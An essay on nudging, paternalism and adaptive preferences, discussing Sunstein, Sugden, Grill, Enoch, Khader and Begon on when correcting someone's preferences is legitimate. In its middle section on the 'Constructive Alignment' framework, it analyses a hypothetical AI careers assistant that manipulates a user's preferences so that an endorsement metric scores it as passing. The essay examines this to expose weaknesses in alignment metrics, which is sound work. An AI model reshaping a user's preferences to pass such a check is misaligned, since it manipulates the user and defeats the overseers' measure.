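Sunstein (2017) replied in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* by separating three kinds of case. In the first, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them act on those preferences, as a signpost would. In the second, people have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or the nudge shapes what they prefer afterwards.

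Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes one of Sunstein's examples of the difficult category. A woman is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but limited, and she prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world the default is the expensive Gold plan, and she prefers that. If asked afterwards, she would endorse whichever plan she had, so both defaults pass the test. Her later judgement can work as a veto on a plan she comes to hate, but an official cannot use it to choose which of these two plans to make the default.

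For such cases, Sunstein suggests that we may have to inquire directly into people's welfare, or look at what informed people typically select when they choose actively. Looking at informed choices could be a sensible way to set a default. If 70 of 100 well-informed people choose Gold, Gold will probably suit more people than Bronze. But this woman may be one of the other 30, so the official has learned very little about her. An official who inquires directly into welfare must rely on a view of what welfare is, and can no longer claim to be leaving the judgement to her.

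Sugden stood by his charge in a rejoinder. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he thinks that if preferences depend on context, we can't use them to decide which context to adopt, whether people express them before or after the nudge. This seems right about the health plans, where asking the woman earlier would not help because she may have had no preference to report. His objection is less damaging where people have views about the context itself. Someone who knows that she sticks with defaults may have a firm opinion about who should set them, and she can hold that opinion whichever plan she is in.

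### When the intervention produces the endorsement

People's endorsement of a correction may itself be an effect of the correction. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, raise this problem for Paul and Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards. For example, cafeteria customers might learn that the management rearranged the counter to encourage healthy eating, and agree that this was in their interest. Fabian and Dold object that a planner could infer a bias merely because the nudge changed people's behaviour, when there had been no bias before, and that the nudge might even introduce one.

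Their example is a proposal by Kallbekken and Sælen to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, to correct visual illusions that lead people to take too much food. Kallbekken and Sælen argued that customers were just as satisfied as before. But other researchers have found that people treat plate size as a guide to how much they should eat, so smaller plates may work by making people embarrassed to take more. Customers could report the same satisfaction whether the plates had removed a bias or created one, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the plates helped them get what they wanted.

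The problem could be much worse with an AI system that has many chances to influence someone over months of interaction. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers should control how such systems change people's preferences, not just train the systems to satisfy people's current preferences. In its model, θ_t is a person's preferences at time *t*, including her passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. What the system does at each step, and how it presents information, can change the world, her beliefs and her preferences. A trajectory, τ, is the whole course of events up to a final time *T*.

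One of their requirements is reflective endorsement, which they measure as:

*J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)*

*D_refl* measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The system may follow a policy only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance.

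The formula's weakness is that the system can affect θ_T. Suppose Lena uses an AI careers assistant for a year and rates the lives open to her out of ten. Her dissatisfaction is how much higher she rates the best available alternative than the life she got, and the assistant passes if this is no more than 1. At the start, she rates music 8 and accountancy 3. If the assistant steers her into accountancy and her ratings stay the same, her dissatisfaction is 8 − 3 = 5, and the assistant fails. But if it also spends the year praising her interest in spreadsheets and never mentioning concerts, she may end up rating music 4 and accountancy 7. No available life now looks better to her, so her dissatisfaction is 0 and the assistant passes, even though she has the same job. The formula doesn't use her original preferences, θ_0, to assess the result, so it can't distinguish an assistant that served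 her well from one that changed her preferences.

Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this formula alone. They add four other constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values over time.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences.
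- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to preserve her future options when it is unsure what she wants.

Some of these would do little to stop Lena's assistant. It could satisfy inner coherence by changing her wants, goals, identity and values together, so that they conflicted very little. It could satisfy epistemic integrity by telling her only true things about accountancy and nothing new about music. Empowerment would help somewhat, because an assistant unsure about Lena would have to encourage her to keep her pupils and her instruments.

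Most of the protection comes from bounded influence. At each step, the developer measures the distance between the user's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The sum of these distances over time must not exceed a budget. Suppose Lena's rating of music would have stayed at 8 without the assistant, and the assistant lowers it by a third of a point each month. After *n* months the distances add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/6. With a budget of 10, the assistant is within the limit after seven months, when the total is about 9.3. The total would reach 12 in the eighth month, so the budget stops the assistant before her rating falls to 4.

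Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how fast preferences change, so they set a maximum distance at any single time. But as written, this limits how far Lena's preferences may be from the baseline, and a sudden shift counts no more than a gradual one that ends in the same place. The constraint also compares expected preferences. If an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower her rating of music by 2 points, the expected rating would stay the same and the assistant would use none of the budget.

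The baseline also matters a great deal. It might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor's influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since a good system might need to change those preferences a lot. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the tolerances open, and say that choosing them involves normative commitments. Whoever chooses them is a launderer, and could set a loose tolerance for changes he approves of and a tight one for the rest.

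Fabian and Dold look for endorsement in a longer process of learning. They define "agentic" preferences as ones that become fairly stable as a person tries to live up to an ideal of herself, notices how it feels and adjusts. Their example is a would-be astronaut who loves her astrochemistry course but keeps making excuses to skip the gym. If falling short upsets her, the ideal may suit her and she may need a different form of exercise, but if it doesn't, she may be better off as a researcher on the ground. Lena could similarly do some bookkeeping for a year while she kept playing. Her surroundings would still influence her, but nobody would have arranged them to secure her agreement, and she would have many chances to notice if the work didn't suit her.

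### When refusal rests on the error

The safeguard can also block corrections that people need. If Ron's refusal is final, he can turn down medicine A because he believes it doesn't work, which is the mistake his doctor wants to correct. But if the doctor may ignore any refusal she attributes to error, she is in the same position as the adviser who said Lena couldn't have properly understood the figures.

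One way round this is for the doctor to seek a conditional endorsement by asking Ron whether he would want A *if* it were the medicine that cured pneumonia. He can say yes without giving up his false belief, because the question separates what he believes from what he wants. If he says yes, he has endorsed the aim, and only the medical facts remain in dispute, which the doctor can settle with evidence that has nothing to do with his character. If he says no, perhaps because he objects to how the medicine is made, his refusal did not depend on the mistake.

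This doesn't give the doctor permission to treat Ron against his will, but it lets her say what he would prefer without guessing. It works best when a person can imagine not making the mistake. The adviser could ask Lena whether she would want to be an accountant if she enjoyed it, and she might well say yes, but almost anyone would say yes to almost any job on that condition. He learns nothing from her answer unless he has evidence that she would enjoy it, and her present indifference is part of the evidence that she wouldn't.

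### A regress of endorsements

Suppose Lena endorses both the procedure and its result, and a sceptic asks why her endorsement should count. Perhaps a domineering father taught her to approve of anything that sounded prudent. She might reflect on his influence and decide that she agrees with him about prudence, but the sceptic can then ask what shaped that reflection. If every endorsement needs a further endorsement in order to count, she can never give enough of them.

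Rosati's requirement stops the regress at ordinary optimal conditions, which nobody has to endorse. This is reasonable for conditions such as being awake and sober, because few people want to be held to what they say when drunk. Excluding intense emotion is more open to abuse, because an adviser could describe Lena's love of music as an intense emotion and wait for a day when she didn't feel it.

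Kanwal and Tran check for endorsement only at the final time *T*. They acknowledge that the result therefore depends on the date, and mention that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period. If Lena regrets her retraining when she is forty, is glad of it at fifty and regrets it again at sixty, then whoever chooses *T* decides whether the assistant passes.

It would be better to stop reflecting when no particular doubts remain. We check a sum again when we have reason to think we made a mistake, not merely because the last check could have been wrong. If Lena knows how her father influenced her, she should take that into account. But the bare possibility that something has distorted her standards is no reason to dismiss her endorsement, since it would be an equally good reason to dismiss her refusal. Sometimes the particular doubt is about a lifetime of deprivation, which may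 have shaped every standard the person could use to examine it. In that case, more reflection may not help.

### Accepting the procedure and rejecting its result

Lena might choose the adviser, the facts and the timetable herself, agree that the process was fair, and still not want to be an accountant. This can look like cheating, because a voter who accepts the rules of an election has to accept the winner, even if she voted for someone else.

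But an election settles a disagreement between people who want different things and need an outcome that binds them all. Lena's procedure was a way of finding out something about her, like a dating agency's questionnaire. She may have thought all the questions sensible, but if she can't stand the man she is matched with, she has learned that the questionnaire left something out, and she has no obligation to see him again.

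The answer is different if Lena adopted the procedure to bind herself. She may know that she agrees to every tour anyone offers her and always regrets it. She might then ask her adviser to hold her to a decision for six months, whatever she says in the meantime. She expected to object, so her objection does not show that the procedure went wrong. The adviser needs to know why she endorsed the procedure. If she wanted to find out what she would prefer, her considered rejection of the result should normally count against his claim. If she wanted to bind herself, she has authorised him to resist her within the limits she set.

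Rejecting the result doesn't prove that accountancy would be bad for her. The adviser could still tell her that he predicts she would come to like the work once she was doing it, but he would no longer be entitled to present the result as something she wants.

### Respecting choices as well as preferences

An endorsement requirement treats the person's answer as pass or fail. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that several aspects of a person's will deserve respect at once, even when they conflict. He distinguishes respect for what someone wills from care for her well-being. Respecting a choice or preference means thinking one has *some* reason to carry it out or satisfy it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

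According to Grill, we should respect people's choices even when they express no preference. If a man has no preference between two identical hummus wraps and picks the one on the left, taking it from him and handing him the other would be disrespectful. We should also respect preferences that people have had no chance to act on. Grill imagines lending a jacket to a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones. The hiker doesn't think the choice is hers to make, and the trendy jacket won't make her better off, but her preference still gives us a reason to lend it to her.

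Critics of respect for mere choices point out that a person can't genuinely endorse a choice that doesn't reflect her values. Grill replies that she can still identify with it as something she did. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague has good reason to intervene, but it would be somewhat disrespectful to swap the wrap for another without saying anything.

Grill holds that all actual preferences deserve respect, but that those that are also "true" deserve more. He defines a person's true preferences as a subset of the ones she already has, rather than as what she would want with full information, because learning so many facts might change her so much that the resulting preferences could have little to do with her. To find the true preferences, we take those that bear on the situation and check whether it is possible to satisfy them all together. If it is not, we remove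 as few and as weak ones as possible. For example, if someone's wish to eat her cake has an intensity of 2 and her wish to keep it has an intensity of 3, we drop the wish to eat it.

Because this method only removes preferences, it can't give Lena a love of accountancy she has never had. If she wants to stay in music and also wants a comfortable pension, but can't have both, the weaker wish gives way. The adviser might find that security matters more to her than she had admitted, but he would be reporting a wish she already has. The method therefore does well against the alienation that comes from giving people new desires, but Lena may still feel estranged from her own wish for security.

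It also allows intervention in cases where a simple veto would forbid it. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. In Grill's variation, the man believes that crossing is the only way to save his family, and he would risk his life to do it, but in fact nothing he does can save them. His actual preferences, weighted by intensity, favour letting him cross. But his wish to save his family can't be satisfied, so it is not a true preference, and his remaining preferences favour stopping him.

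Projection can re-enter when someone else decides which of a person's preferences the world can satisfy. Grill applies his method to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. Many Witnesses believe that they will live for ever in a paradise on earth. Grill thinks this hope cannot come true, so he removes it from the patient's true preferences, and her wish to recover may then outweigh her wish to avoid the transfusion. He concludes that we have some reason to give her the blood even against her choice. The Witness would say that he has replaced her view of the world with his own. A false belief about a bridge is easy to check, but she and Grill have no agreed way to settle what happens after Armageddon.

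Grill's pluralism reduces the problem because it also counts the patient's signed refusal and her actual preferences. When these two agree, he thinks they will typically mean that nobody should challenge her faith. Overriding either of them, or her idealised preferences, involves a moral loss even when it is the right thing to do. He doubts that there is a principled way to balance the three, so two doctors who accept his view could reach opposite decisions about the same patient. Both would have to admit that they had gone against something she willed, whereas a doctor who relied only on her idealised preferences could deny it.

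## Adaptive preferences: when people endorse what deprivation taught them to want

An endorsement requirement is hardest to apply when deprivation has shaped the standards by which a person would judge a correction. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a young woman, here called Meena, in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia. Women there commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat far more than they need. Meena does this too, and prefers it.

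Suppose an aid worker explains what malnutrition is doing to Meena, gives her plenty of time to think, and asks whether she would prefer an equal share of the food. She understands him but still answers that a good wife feeds her family first. If he may correct her preference only when she endorses the correction, he must leave in place the preference that is harming her. If he insists that she would really prefer to eat, he may be projecting, since everything she has told him suggests otherwise. And if he somehow got her to take an equal share, she would be better nourished, but she might feel ashamed at every meal, and the equality he values would mean nothing to her.

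### The fox and the grapes

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to a restricted set of options. The social theorist Jon Elster coined the term and modelled it on the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster thought people adjust this way without being aware of it, in reaction to the pain of wanting what they can't have. He distinguished this from "character planning", in which the fox deliberately cultivates a taste for fruit it can reach.

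The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is a problem for utilitarians who want to satisfy people's preferences. Keeping the grapes from him seems to do him no harm, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, argued that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes. He also saw that if preferences adapted without limit, satisfying them would give us no guidance. For example, if a council can build either a well or a school in a village, and the villagers will come to prefer whichever they get, their later preferences can't help the council choose.

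The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people whose deprivation is much more serious. His examples include a beggar without hope, a housewife whose husband dominates her, and a man hardened to unemployment. They take pleasure in small mercies, so anyone who measured their welfare by their satisfaction would miss how badly off they are. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, points out that many of these people are well aware of their suffering and try hard to suppress it, so they need not be fooling themselves as the fox is. Exposing self-deception won't help someone who has knowingly lowered her hopes.

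### Settling for second best

Many choices that look adaptive involve no change of preference. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, but discovers that she lacks the talent and becomes a philosopher. Suppose her original ranking was:

composer > philosopher > lawyer.

She can choose philosophy over law without changing this ranking. Her preference adapts, in Enoch's sense, only if she comes to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Even then, her preference has not adapted if she changed her mind because she learned that composers have little time for their families, which is a fact about the career itself.

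Enoch thinks true adaptation is often irrational in one respect. The teenager stops wanting to compose because wanting it makes her unhappy, not because composing has turned out to be less worthwhile. He compares this to believing the number of stars is even because someone offered you money to believe it. The adaptation may still be very sensible, since she could have a much better life if she stopped longing for music. Enoch also sees no reason to consider her new preference any less her own.

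Meena might similarly be making the best of bad options. If her husband's family would shun her for eating more, she could go hungry while wishing things were different. Enoch says that taking away a woman's best remaining option, without changing what made it the best, adds insult to injury. He also denies that she consents to the whole set of options by choosing one of them. She has consented to this option over the others, and can still complain that she had no better ones.

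The aid worker could therefore ask Meena what she would choose if nobody would think less of her for eating. If she says she would eat, she already has the preference he hoped to find, and he can work on the obstacles. If she sincerely says she would still eat last, she has the preference that poses a problem for an endorsement requirement. He would have to ask her in private, and even then she might be afraid to answer. Enoch warns that finding out which description fits a particular woman may be very hard, and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable.

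### Stricter conditions on preferences

Since information about nutrition did not change Meena's mind, a preference theorist could make the ideal conditions more demanding and ask what she would want if she had grown up among people who treated women as equals. Mozaffar Qizilbash argues in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that stricter requirements of this kind increase the danger that policies will override people's actual desires. He finds a related problem in Thaler and Sunstein's account, which relies on preferences so idealised that no planner could use them in practice, though in principle they could justify intervening in a very wide range of cases.

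Idealising preferences further to correct for adaptation makes both projection and alienation more likely. If Meena had grown up among equals, she would have different memories and attachments, and perhaps a different husband. The aid worker would have to invent most of this other Meena, and Rosati's doubt about the authority of an informed self applies even more strongly to someone so different from the actual Meena.

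Ben Colburn, whose account Begon adopts for questions about well-being, proposes a test that idealises the person less. He thinks a preference is adaptive if it depends on a covert influence, one that could not explain the person's commitment if she knew about it. Begon's example is a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She doesn't share the teacher's view that women are unsuited to science, so once she realises what happened, she has to find another reason for her choice or abandon it.

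Colburn's test is also narrower than Elster's. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people adjust unconsciously to reality all the time, usually without harm. An adult who can't remember why she stopped wanting to be an astronaut may have good reasons for liking her job. Colburn's test doesn't flag such preferences. And because it relies on the person's own convictions, a launderer has few chances to substitute his own.

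It also leaves Meena's preference unchanged. If someone points out that she eats last because her community taught her that women should, she can agree and add that her community was right. Begon calls this the coherent internalisation of oppressive norms. Tests of consistency or self-knowledge will not detect it, because Meena's beliefs fit together and she knows where they came from.

### Nussbaum's list and Khader's deliberation

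Nussbaum judges such preferences by their content. On Begon's reading, she regards a preference as adaptive if someone formed it in response to diminished options and it is for something that, according to a theory of justice and central human goods, people ought not to prefer. On this view, a woman's carefully considered preference to stay with a violent partner is unreliable, while her unconsidered preference for economic independence is reliable.

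Nussbaum's list deals with Meena's case easily, and it avoids projection as long as Nussbaum says that hunger is bad for Meena and doesn't claim that Meena would rather eat. But the preferences of people who sincerely reject something on the list count for less than those of people who accept it. That hardly matters for food, which Meena needs for almost anything else she might want. It matters more for goods such as political participation, which some people knowingly give up for a religious life.

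Serene Khader, who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, also judges preferences partly by their content, but she adds a claim about what would change them. She calls a preference adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic well-being, arose under unjust conditions, and would disappear with better conditions or information. An oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango is not adaptive, because it doesn't harm her. A well-off climber's preference for dangerous mountains isn't either, because no injustice produced it.

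Khader also wants practitioners to work out what would help people flourish by deliberating with them, instead of deciding beforehand. She thinks hardly anyone has a completely distorted view of the world. People may be mistaken about facts but not values, accept some parts of their oppression and question others, or give up one kind of well-being to protect another. Meena might tell the aid worker that she eats last but is determined that her daughter won't, and their deliberation could start there.

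Deliberation has the weaknesses of any method of eliciting preferences, and Meena has more reason than most to please a visitor who hands out food. It would be better evidence if her preference changed after she had spent some years with her own money, among neighbours who ate with their husbands. But if her preference stayed the same, Khader's definition would imply that it had never been adaptive. To avoid that conclusion, an aid worker could always say that conditions had not yet improved enough, much as Lena's adviser could always say that she hadn't taken in the figures.

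### Enoch on preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch does not ask what Meena would prefer under better conditions. He asks how much authority her actual preference has, given how she came by it. His argument is roughly this:

1. We have reason to respect people's choices largely because, when they choose by their own values, they shape their own lives.
2. If injustice against someone has shaped her preference, then when she acts on it, the people who wronged her are shaping her life.
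3. So her choice lacks much of the value that would normally give us reason to respect it.

The conclusion applies even if Meena endorses her preference wholeheartedly. Enoch thinks that complete harmony among her desires would only show how deep the oppression goes. The fox's case is different because nobody wronged him by letting the grapes grow too high. If Aesop had taken the fox's own grapes and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his new preference would lack authority too.

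The injustice must also cause the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room that contains little but a piano, and the victim still loves playing after his release. Enoch doesn't think the crime makes this love any less the victim's own, because the injustice of the captivity played no part in causing it. He admits he can't say exactly what the right way is. How much authority a preference loses depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

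This argument has the important advantage of supplying no substitute preference. An aid worker who accepts it may give less weight to Meena's refusal, but it doesn't entitle him to say that she would rather eat, so he need not project a preference onto her. Enoch also doesn't treat her lack of autonomy as a reason to interfere. Other reasons to leave her alone remain, including the risk that intervention will fail and the difficulty of tracing what caused her preference. Refusing to take her word about her own life may also violate what he calls her sovereignty, meaning her final say over that life.

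But the second premise may cover too much. A woman whose employer underpays her because of her sex might devote her life to campaigning for equal pay. The injustice shaped her commitment, and did so because it was unjust, but we would not normally respect the commitment any less. Enoch could reply that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it with full knowledge of its origins. He adds that the motives behind that endorsement must not have the same defect, which is presumably why Meena's endorsement fails. But the campaigner's indignation also came from the way her employer treated her. Anyone who treats the two cases differently has to decide that injustice distorted Meena's judgement but improved the campaigner's, and may be basing that decision on which preference they admire.

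Dale Dorsey denies that adaptive preferences are a morally special category, and there is a good case for his view. Nearly everyone adjusts what she wants to what she can get, and many people are happier for it. When a preference seems objectionable, we can usually explain why without mentioning adaptation. The fox has a false belief about the grapes, and Meena is hungry because her community treats her unfairly. Enoch's position is closer to Dorsey's than it may appear, since he thinks preferences lose their authority because of injustice, and that the philosopher who adapted to her lack of musical talent is as autonomous as before. If Dorsey is right, evidence that someone has adapted is a reason to look for a mistake or an injustice, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

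### Disability and the adaptation explanation

Observers often skip that further step when disabled people describe their own lives. Begon reports growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many disabled people also refuse cures and deny that their lives are inherently worse. Yet many non-disabled people consider becoming disabled one of the greatest misfortunes that can happen to anyone. Albrecht and Devlieger called this mismatch the "disability paradox" in 1999.

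Observers can appeal to adaptation as a quick way to resolve it. If disabled people have merely come to terms with a bad situation, their satisfaction is no evidence that the situation is good. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, warns that using this explanation carelessly can entrench existing biases. She would distrust a person's preference only where it clearly conflicts with the rest of their life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. Begon finds this test too unreliable, because women who have absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict, and people can be anxious in lives they have good reason to prefer.

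Begon proposes asking what we want to use the preference for. A *well-being adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what is good for the person, because it depends on the kind of hidden influence Colburn described. A *justice adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what society owes her. A person can be reliable about one and unreliable about the other, as these cases, mostly Begon's, show.

| Case | Poor guide to her well-being? | Poor guide to what she is owed? |
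|---|---|---|
| A deaf woman has no interest in music, for reasons she would stand by | No | No |
| A deaf woman avoids music because of influences she would reject if she knew of them | Yes | No |
| A disabled woman turns down a university that would treat her badly, but would like to attend an accessible one | No | Yes |
| A deaf woman wants no part in politics because of influences she would reject if she knew of them | Yes | Yes |

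The woman who turns down the university is not confused, and staying away may be best for her while the university remains as it is. But her choice is not evidence that she has what she is entitled to, or that she gave up an education voluntarily. Begon proposes making the university accessible and consulting her about how to do it, since there is no reason to doubt what she says she would prefer.

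Sometimes people's values change along with their choices. Someone whom employers have repeatedly rejected may decide that she doesn't need meaningful work and put her energy into friends and hobbies. Begon regards this as rational, and accepts that these new priorities may be a good guide to the person's interests in her present circumstances. But it does not follow that work is unimportant to justice. Begon thinks that new opportunities may not be enough in such cases, and that people may also need discussion and teaching to see why those opportunities could be valuable to them.

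Separating the two purposes is an improvement, because it lets us object to the way employers treat this woman without telling her that she is unhappy. But it still requires judgement. Begon can treat missing music differently from missing politics only because she thinks justice requires opportunities for political engagement and for some kind of aesthetic experience, but not for music in particular. Describing the goods broadly avoids some needless disputes. A paraplegic who sees no great value in walking may value mobility as much as anyone, and a wheelchair in a town without steps could give her that. But the teaching Begon recommends could easily become projection if the teacher had already decided what his pupils should come to value.

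### Are the observers projecting, or do the reports understate a loss?

Research on colostomy patients, who pass waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag, gives some support to both sides. People with permanent colostomies report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than people with temporary ones, but they would still prefer to live without a colostomy (discussed by Railton, cited in Enoch).

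The first finding counts against observers who judge a condition by imagining how dreadful it would be, since the patients had imagined it too and were too pessimistic. The difference between permanent and temporary patients suggests that people adapt, but adapting doesn't make the permanent patients' reports mistaken. A man who has stopped minding his bag has fewer miserable days than one who still minds, so his higher rating may be accurate.

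Observers are projecting, as the intern did with Mr R., if their only evidence that an answer is distorted is that they find it hard to believe. They may believe a disabled woman who says she is miserable but put her answer down to adaptation if she says she is happy. Yet they may never doubt a man of sixty who says he no longer minds that he never played professional football. People who became disabled as adults are particularly useful witnesses because they have lived with and without a disability. If observers discount these people's reports on the grounds that they have forgotten what they lost, and those of people disabled from birth on the grounds that they never knew, nobody is left to correct the observers, most of whom have never been disabled.

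The patients still wish to live without a colostomy, which shows how self-reports could understate a loss. Their ratings may be sincere and still leave out something they care about. Researchers could look for such omissions by asking disabled people what they would change and what they would give up to change it. They could also ask about particular things, such as pain or how often people see friends, in addition to life as a whole.

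They could also see what happens when people's options improve. Suppose a wheelchair user rates her life 8 out of 10 in a town where she can't board the buses. The town buys accessible ones, and she starts going out four evenings a week instead of one. A year later she again rates her life 8, but says that her old life deserved a 5. Apparently, low expectations had raised her first rating. Her revised rating could also be wrong, since she now judges her old life by new habits, but it is good evidence because she can say what she was missing and she chooses to use the buses.

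Her first rating, though, understated the harm of having no bus she could board. That would not show that being unable to walk was bad for her in itself. Observers would need separate evidence for that, such as her saying she would gladly accept a safe and free cure. If she considered one carefully and turned it down, they would have to find a false belief or a hidden influence behind her refusal before they discounted it.
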